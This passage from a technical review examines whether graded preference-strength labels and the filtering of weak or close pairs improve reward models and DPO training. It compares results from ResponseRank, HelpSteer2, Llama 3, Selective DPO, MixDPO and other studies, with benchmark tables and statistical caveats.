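Stated strength gained 0.6 points over the plain loss on RewardBench 2, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.414). The standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.9 to 2.1 points, so the result is compatible with a small loss or with a gain larger than most in this literature. Agreement gained 3.0 points, far more than variation between runs would explain.

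On new MultiPref pairs, the apparent gain from stated strength is larger, but most of it seems to come from the ranking loss limiting overfitting, which a developer could also do by stopping training earlier. Training with stated strengths gave 73.9% accuracy, compared with 70.9% for the plain loss after three passes through the data. The plain loss reached 74.2% when training stopped after two passes, and training with random strengths gave 72.2%.

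The 3.0-point gain from agreement scores also required four times as much annotation, since the scores combine all four annotations per pair and the plain model saw only one. The gain also depends on how training uses the scores. When Kaufmann and colleagues turned the same scores into soft labels, the gain on RewardBench 2 was only 0.5 points (p = 0.314). Training on targets based on the average preference, which also correct the direction when the sampled annotator was in a minority, gave a result 0.4 points below the plain loss (p = 0.694).

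In theory, graded labels should help most when data are scarce. The scores on RewardBench 2 show no sign of this:

| Share of the training data | Plain loss | Stated strength | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.2 | 31.1 | 30.0 |
| 30% | 40.8 | 39.8 | 41.2 |
| 50% | 46.2 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| 70% | 49.0 | 48.7 | 53.1 |
| 100% | 52.6 | 53.2 | 55.6 |

With a tenth of the data, both kinds of strength lowered the score. One likely reason is that all runs made three passes through the data, so the smallest runs had only a few dozen updates and the models were undertrained. The plain loss also did worse at that size with two passes than with three. Giving every model the same number of updates would test the theory better.

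An advantage of one point from a single run can easily be chance. RewardBench scores in the MultiPref runs had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so two runs of the same method would typically differ by 2 or 3 points. Among the single-run experiments, the HelpSteer2 comparison found differences of about 1 point, and many of the differences between the cutpoint methods and the older ones are no larger than 3. The MultiPref figure isn't an exact guide to the other studies, because part of the variation comes from changing the training pairs and the sampled annotations, and larger models may vary less.

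### Whether skew or noise limited the stated labels

Kaufmann and colleagues give two likely reasons for the small gain from stated strength. One is label skew, since MultiPref has more slight preferences than clear ones. The other is that people's reports of their own preference strength are noisy.

Skew matters here because of how ResponseRank builds its rankings. MultiPref's labels have only two strengths, so each ranking can contain at most one clear and one slight preference from the same annotator. The 33.1% of comparisons left without a partner use the plain loss. If every annotator had the same mix of labels, the share without a partner would be the difference between the two label shares:

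| Slight | Clear | Comparisons without a partner |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 67% | 33% | 33% |
| 80% | 20% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 80% |

If 90% of preferences were labeled slight, four in five comparisons would contribute no information about strength. This is partly a result of the design. Each clear preference could instead be ranked against several different slight ones, but the loss would then depend heavily on a few clear labels.

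Two further experiments bear on the question, but both used annotator agreement rather than stated strength. The advantage on RewardBench 2 shrank as the researchers removed strength information from more comparisons, and it disappeared when about 75% was missing. If the decline were steady, losing a third of the information would still leave a gain of about 1.7 points, compared with the 0.6-point gain from stated strength. This suggests that the missing partners are only part of the explanation.

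In the other experiment, the researchers shuffled some of the agreement scores between comparisons. With half of the scores shuffled, models trained on full-size rankings did worse than models trained with the plain loss, while models trained on rankings of two declined much less. Noise can therefore erase the benefit of strength information. But nobody knows how much shuffling matches the noise in people's stated strengths, and the stated labels were already used with the more robust rankings of two.

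Agreement scores also differ from stated labels in ways that neither experiment controls for. They take more than two values, which allowed rankings of 4.58 comparisons on average, and performance improved with longer rankings. They also show which pairs the annotators disagreed on, which helps the model give less weight to doubtful winners. A single annotator's "slight" label provides less information about disagreement, even if it is honest.

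The stated labels seem to contain some information about strength, since models trained on them scored 5.5 points higher on RewardBench 2 than models trained on random strengths. This difference somewhat overstates the labels' value, because a third of the comparisons with stated labels used the plain loss and so were not exposed to the damage that a wrong ranking can do.

The most direct evidence available therefore does not separate the effects of skew and noise. A developer could separate them by reducing the agreement scores to two levels, with the same 67–33 split as the stated labels, and building the rankings in the same way. If the gain fell to about 0.6 points, coarse and skewed labels would be enough to explain the weak result. If it stayed well above that, the stated labels would have to be of lower quality than the agreement scores. The developer could also discard slight preferences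 at random until each annotator had equal numbers of both labels, then compare the ranking loss with the plain loss on the remaining pairs.

### Changing the labels on the same pairs

The cleanest test of label skew would keep the pairs and their winners fixed and change only the strength labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* comes closest. The researchers altered between 25% and 100% of the labels in HelpSteer2, either by moving each one step up or down the seven-level scale at random or by replacing it with a random level. They then trained Llama on the altered data with mirrored cutpoints.

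| Share of labels altered | RewardBench, labels moved one step | RewardBench, labels replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

Moving every label one step up or down, with equal probability, did no visible harm. The researchers describe this as robustness to annotators who consistently use the scale too strongly or too weakly, but the experiment doesn't model such annotators, whose labels would all shift in the same direction.

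The altered labels also have much the same distribution as the originals. Half of the "slightly better" labels become 0 and half become "better", while every 0 becomes "slightly better" for one response or the other. Applied to the dataset's label shares, these rules give:

| Labels | Zero | Slightly better | Better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22% | 33% | 28% | 17% |
| All moved one step | 17% | 36% | 25% | 22% |
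| All replaced at random | 14% | 29% | 29% | 29% |

A one-step move also can't reverse which response is preferred. At worst, it turns a slight preference into a 0. The stable scores therefore show that a reward model can tolerate one-level errors when the direction is mostly right, but the experiment doesn't test the effect of skew.

Replacing labels at random makes the distribution more even, but it also marks the wrong response as better in three of every seven altered pairs that originally had a winner. These errors are enough to explain the fall in accuracy.

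Scores in the one-step column range from 80.8 to 84.6 with no trend, and the model trained entirely on altered labels scored highest. Most of that range is therefore probably variation between runs, and it is as wide as many of the gaps between methods in the paper's main results.

Kaufmann and colleagues also changed strength values while keeping the pairs fixed. They counted a slight preference as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 of a clear one when calculating agreement, and performance changed little. Their method uses only the order of the agreement scores, so methods that use strength to set a loss margin or loss weight should be more sensitive to the choice of value.

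None of these experiments varies label skew alone. A researcher could do this with HelpSteer2 by relabelling every "better" pair as "slightly better", which would leave 79% of training pairs at one level and 21% at the other. Training reward models with each loss on both versions, using many seeds, would show how much worse the models get when annotators stop using the middle of the scale.

### Benefits that accuracy can miss

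Most of these tests count only how often the reward model gives the better response a higher score. Strength labels are meant to improve the gaps between scores, which can happen without changing any ranking. Accuracy could therefore stay the same even if the labels help reinforcement learning.

Kaufmann and colleagues found a possible example, in simulated control tasks, of strength labels improving trained agents without making the reward model more accurate. They used the tasks' true rewards to generate both the preferences and their strengths, trained reward models on 4,000 comparisons, and then trained agents against those models. In a task where a car merges onto a highway, reward models had almost the same accuracy with the plain loss (84.5%) as with the ranking loss, which uses the strengths (84.3%). But agents trained with the ranking model earned an average reward of 12.1, compared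 with 11.6 for the plain model. Results on other tasks were mixed. With strength information, a simulated swimmer scored far higher, though its results varied greatly over the five runs, and a walking robot did slightly worse. Since the strengths came directly from the true rewards, human labels would probably help less.

RewardBench 2's Ties section also tests the gaps between scores. Kaufmann and colleagues saw some of their largest gains from agreement in this section, along with safety and mathematics. Stated strength helped in the same areas, but less. This supports the idea that strength information improves the spacing of scores as well as their order.

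Tests on language models themselves have found little. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct directly on HelpSteer2-Preference with three versions of DPO, using the plain loss, a margin and a weight:

| DPO loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Loss margin | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Loss weight | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

All three tests use a language model as the judge. Wang and colleagues conclude that weighting works best, but the differences on AlpacaEval are less than half of one standard error, and those on Arena Hard are about a tenth of the reported margin of error. The lead on MT-Bench is also small, and they used that test to choose which version of each model to keep. The original model scored 55.7 on Arena Hard, higher than all three of these models.

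DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, so these results can't show whether better score gaps help reinforcement learning. In their main reinforcement learning experiments, Wang and colleagues used only the reward model trained with weights and ExPO. The language model scored 85.0 on Arena Hard when trained with one algorithm and 58.6 with another, a difference many times larger than any they found between ways of using strength labels.

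## Training experiments that drop or keep weak preferences

A developer can also use strength labels to decide which pairs to train on. The simplest rule is to discard the weak pairs, which is equivalent to giving them a loss weight of zero. A small positive weight would reduce their influence without removing it. Several papers report gains from removing close or doubtful pairs, but most trained a language model directly instead of a reward model, and none used human strength labels to choose which pairs to remove.

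### Llama 3's filtering rule

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta discarded pairs with similar responses and kept only those that annotators had labelled "significantly better" or "better". It used all the remaining pairs collected up to that point to train the reward model, and mainly those from the latest batches to train the language model.

How much data survives depends on the label skew. With two invented sets of labels, the rule would keep half of the pairs or fewer than one in six:

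| Skew | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Marginally better | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Heavy | 3% | 12% | 35% | 50% | 15% |

If a vendor charges $12 for each pair, a usable pair costs $24 under the mild skew and $80 under the heavy one. The remaining labels can still be skewed, as in the heavy example, where 80% of them are "better". A similar rule for HelpSteer2-Preference would drop "slightly better" and keep about 57% of the 6,766 training pairs, or roughly 3,900. NVIDIA had already excluded the pairs that averaged zero.

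The main argument for dropping weak preferences is that they are wrong more often. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, annotators pick the wrong winner in 30% of the 700 pairs labeled "slightly better". Dropping those 700 pairs cuts the share of wrong labels from 23% to 8%, but it removes 490 correct labels along with the 210 wrong ones.

Meta did not publish a test of the rule, so its effect on Llama 3 is unknown. Elsewhere in the project, Meta kept only the code examples that an earlier Llama 3 model had given a perfect score. Benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter had removed many of the hardest prompts. The model was trained to imitate those examples, which had no strength labels, but a filter on preference strength could also remove many hard prompts if weak labels are more common on them.

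### Why close pairs can harm direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) scores a response by the change in its log-probability since training began, multiplied by a constant β. If β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and that of the rejected response by 15, the score gap is 0.1 × (−5 + 15) = 1. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, even though the model has become less likely to write the chosen response.

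This side effect is called likelihood displacement. Pang and colleagues link it to pairs of similar responses, and suggest that the small differences make the gradients unstable. Meta described a related problem with formatting tokens that appear in both responses, since DPO trains the model to make the same tokens both more and less likely. Meta excluded these tokens from the loss and added a term that rewards the model for reproducing the chosen response.

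A reward model only scores finished text, so likelihood displacement can't affect it. Close pairs could therefore harm DPO and still be useful for training a reward model.

### The case for dropping difficult pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured how hard each pair was for a model to learn. They split the data in half, trained a model with DPO on one half and calculated its loss on each pair in the other. After three such splits, they ranked the pairs by average loss, discarded the hardest half of UltraFeedback and trained on the rest from easiest to hardest.

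This method, Selective DPO, had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2: 28.9% versus 12.5% for a Mistral model, and 25.3% versus 15.5% for Llama 3 8B. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's across 805 questions. Gao and colleagues took the DPO figures from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gain. But in their own runs with a shared training recipe, all four models they tested also did better without the difficult pairs.

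Mislabelled pairs could explain why removing difficult pairs helps. To test this, the researchers reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset, but performance still dropped. They conclude that wrong labels are not the main cause. The test rules out that most of these labels were wrong, but a large minority could still be. If 30% were wrong, reversing all of them would make 70% wrong.

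Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. The best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. A filter tuned on a small model may therefore discard pairs that a larger one could learn from. Gao and colleagues validated the method only for DPO.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, selected pairs by score gap. In one comparison they used an existing reward model to find the 2,000 pairs with the largest gaps, the 2,000 closest to zero and the 2,000 most negative, where the reward model preferred the rejected response. They then trained a small Llama model on each set with DPO. The table gives the resulting win rates, with GPT-4 as judge:

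| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Anthropic helpful and harmless | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gaps | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Gaps near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative gaps | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on close pairs gave results 4 to 10 points worse than training on random pairs, but training on pairs with negative gaps was far worse. Much of the benefit of filtering may therefore come from removing labels that are probably wrong, and a rule that drops every weak label also removes correct ones. On two of the three datasets, training on 2,000 random pairs also beat training on the full dataset. Some of the advantage that papers report for small, selected datasets may come from shorter training, so a random sample of the same size is a fairer comparison than the full dataset.

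Their full method, BeeS, combines the reward model's gap with one from a small model trained with DPO on 2,000 pairs. It converts each gap to a probability that the label is right, then combines the probabilities. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.97, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.69, so a low probability from either model lowers a pair's rank. Llama 3 8B was tested on AlpacaEval 2 using the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. It scored 19.5% when trained on 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs chosen by BeeS, a tenth of the dataset, compared with 17.3% when trained on all the pairs and 12.3% on a random 6,000.

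Which pairs count as close depends on the measure. Deng and colleagues also selected pairs whose responses were nearly equal on a measure of how much the prompt helps predict each response. In three of four comparisons, models trained on these pairs had a higher length-controlled win rate than models trained on random pairs.

Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two responses' AI-given ratings. They took 5,000 random pairs from each group and trained Llama 3 8B on each set with DPO. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the rating difference shrank. The three sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the result. But the experiment doesn't show whether adding the closest pairs to the clearer ones would hurt or help.

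Training on close pairs may also improve a model less without making it worse. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, generated 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. When the chosen response scored two standard deviations above the mean, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% if the rejected response was two standard deviations below the mean, but only 34.6% if it was one standard deviation above. None of the pairings left a model worse than before training. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest, the widest possible gap, gave a result about 3 points below that of the best pairing.

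### Keeping close pairs by imitation

Pang and colleagues argue that DPO is the wrong way to use close pairs, but that the pairs themselves are still useful. Their 2026 method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the clearer pairs, from the largest rating difference to the smallest. It then uses the 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with differences below 0.5 for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. They compared the method with ordinary DPO and Selective DPO:

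| Base model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 3.9% | 5.5% | 10.2% | 4.98 |
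| Mistral 7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

MixDPO beat ordinary DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, but with Llama it scored nearly 4 points lower on Arena-Hard. The table also weakens the case for dropping difficult pairs. Gao and colleagues had found that Selective DPO raised Llama's length-controlled win rate from 18.2% to 24.9%, but in this table it lowered that rate slightly. The two papers used different judges. Selective DPO still nearly doubled Llama's ordinary win rate, so part of its benefit may come from longer answers, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge their method tends to favour.

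Pang and colleagues gave three models the same DPO training on the clearer pairs to separate the effect of the close pairs from that of the training order. One model then continued with DPO on the close pairs, one stopped, and one was trained to imitate the chosen responses in the close pairs. Imitation clearly improved the length-controlled win rate over stopping, without lowering the ordinary win rate much. This is the most direct evidence that close pairs are worth keeping, but imitation never uses the rejected responses, so the gain shows only that the chosen responses are good examples to copy, not that the preferences themselves were informative.

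The method is also sensitive to the cutoff. When the researchers used imitation for the 18,653 pairs closest in rating, the length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 6.5%, and with 30,653 pairs it fell to 3.8%, well below ordinary DPO. Many pairs with modest rating differences therefore seem more useful as comparisons than as examples to imitate, which counts against a rule that discards half the data. The researchers chose the cutoff on the same benchmark they used to report the gain from the best setting, so that gain is probably somewhat overstated.

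### Correcting doubtful labels for reward models

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University trained ten reward models on Anthropic's human comparisons, each with the data in a different random order. They estimated each pair's preference strength by averaging the ten models' gaps between the scores of the two responses.

The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, even though the models were trained on those labels. The researchers also had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. It agreed with the human choice on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54.4% of the pairs with averages near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages.

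Next, the team divided the training pairs into ten equal groups by average gap and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two groups with the lowest average gaps did worse than random guessing on the validation set. Those trained on the next two groups, whose average gaps were near zero, were right about half the time. The remaining groups produced much better models, although the group with the largest gaps did not produce the best one.

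These results suggest treating wrong labels differently from weak ones. Reversing the labels in the lowest two groups improved the models, because most of those labels seem to have been wrong. Gao and colleagues' reversal may have failed because it covered 40% of the pairs, which probably included many correct labels. The Fudan team found that for pairs with almost no difference, soft labels had almost no effect and a loss margin helped slightly.

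The team then trained reward models on the whole dataset. In some runs it reversed or softened the doubtful labels, and in some it added a loss margin based on the average gap. On the original human labels, the uncorrected models scored higher at their peak, then declined as training continued. The models with corrected labels were steadier on pairs labelled by GPT-4 and on pairs where GPT-4 and the annotators agreed. Using these models in reinforcement learning without a drift penalty made training more stable and clearly improved responses to harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on helpfulness.

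Whether the corrections made the data more accurate depends on how much one trusts GPT-4 over the annotators. A negative average can mean that an annotator made a mistake or had unusual tastes. In the second case, reversing the label would record the opposite of what the annotator thought.

A developer with strength labels could also collect extra judgements on the weakest pairs instead of discarding them. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *RLTHF*. They had a language model label every pair and trained a reward model on the result. They then reversed the labels that the reward model contradicted most strongly, sent other doubtful pairs to human annotators, and repeated the process. On Anthropic's data and OpenAI's summaries, the final labels were about as accurate as full human annotation, with 6–7% of the human work.

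### Whose preferences and which model

These studies differ in who chose the winner, how they measured strength and what they trained:

| Source | Who chose the winner | Measure of strength | Model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | People | Human strength labels | Reward model and language model |
| Gao and colleagues | AI | Loss on held-out pairs | Language model |
| Deng and colleagues | People or AI | Score gaps from models | Language model |
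| Pang and colleagues | AI | Difference between AI ratings | Language model |
| Xiao and colleagues | AI | Reward model's score gap | Language model |
| Wang and colleagues at Fudan | People | Average gap from ten reward models | Reward model, then language model |
| Xu and colleagues | AI, corrected by people | Reward model's score gap | Reward model, then language model |

Only Meta used human strength labels, and it published no comparison. The other measures can pick out different pairs as weak than human labels do. An annotator may choose "slightly better" for a small improvement that everyone notices, such as the extra temperature unit in the recipe example. A reward model could learn that preference easily and give the pair a consistently positive score gap. An annotator may also choose "much better" for a response that avoids a subtle error models miss. A filter based on score gaps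 or training loss would keep the recipe pair and drop the one with the error, while Llama 3's rule would do the reverse.

### Ranking similar, good responses

Meta later generated 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, usually with its best current model, and used Llama 3's reward model to pick one for further training. Responses from the same strong model are often close in quality, so the reward model had to make the kind of comparison that the filter had removed.

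Suppose every strongly labelled pair has one correct response and one with a serious error, while in the weakly labelled pairs both responses are correct but one is clearer. A reward model trained only on the strong pairs learns to detect errors but gets no training signal to reward clarity. If the correct responses in those pairs are also longer, it may learn to reward length. When it ranks 20 correct responses, it could then pick the longest even if others are clearer. An accuracy test of obvious comparisons would not reveal the problem.

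Filtering also distorts the score gaps, in the same way as discarding ties. Suppose each annotator perceives the true gap plus a logistic error, as in Rao and Kupper's model, and the developer drops every pair with a perceived gap below 1 in either direction:

| True gap | Judgements kept | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 62% | 1.43 |
| 3 | 90% | 3.89 |

The smallest gap grows by 45% and the largest by 30%, so weak preferences have relatively more influence in reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues see some inflation as useful because random label errors shrink the learned scores, and selecting large gaps offsets this. But the two effects may not cancel, and the right amount of filtering would depend on how noisy the labels are.

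Weak labels may add little accuracy. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model was trained on all four levels of preference strength but did little better than chance on the weakest. Dropping only the weakest level would probably do less harm than dropping the two weakest, as Llama 3's rule does. Researchers could test the effect of dropping the weakest level in HelpSteer2-Preference by training one reward model without the "slightly better" pairs and another on an equally large random sample of all pairs, then comparing the models on new pairs of similar, good responses.

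The edited responses in Meta's data gave the reward model another source of small differences. Many of these edits probably leave most of the text unchanged, so the model can learn from them what makes a good response slightly better. The direction of the preference is also more reliable than in an ordinary weak pair, because the annotator made the edit to improve the response.
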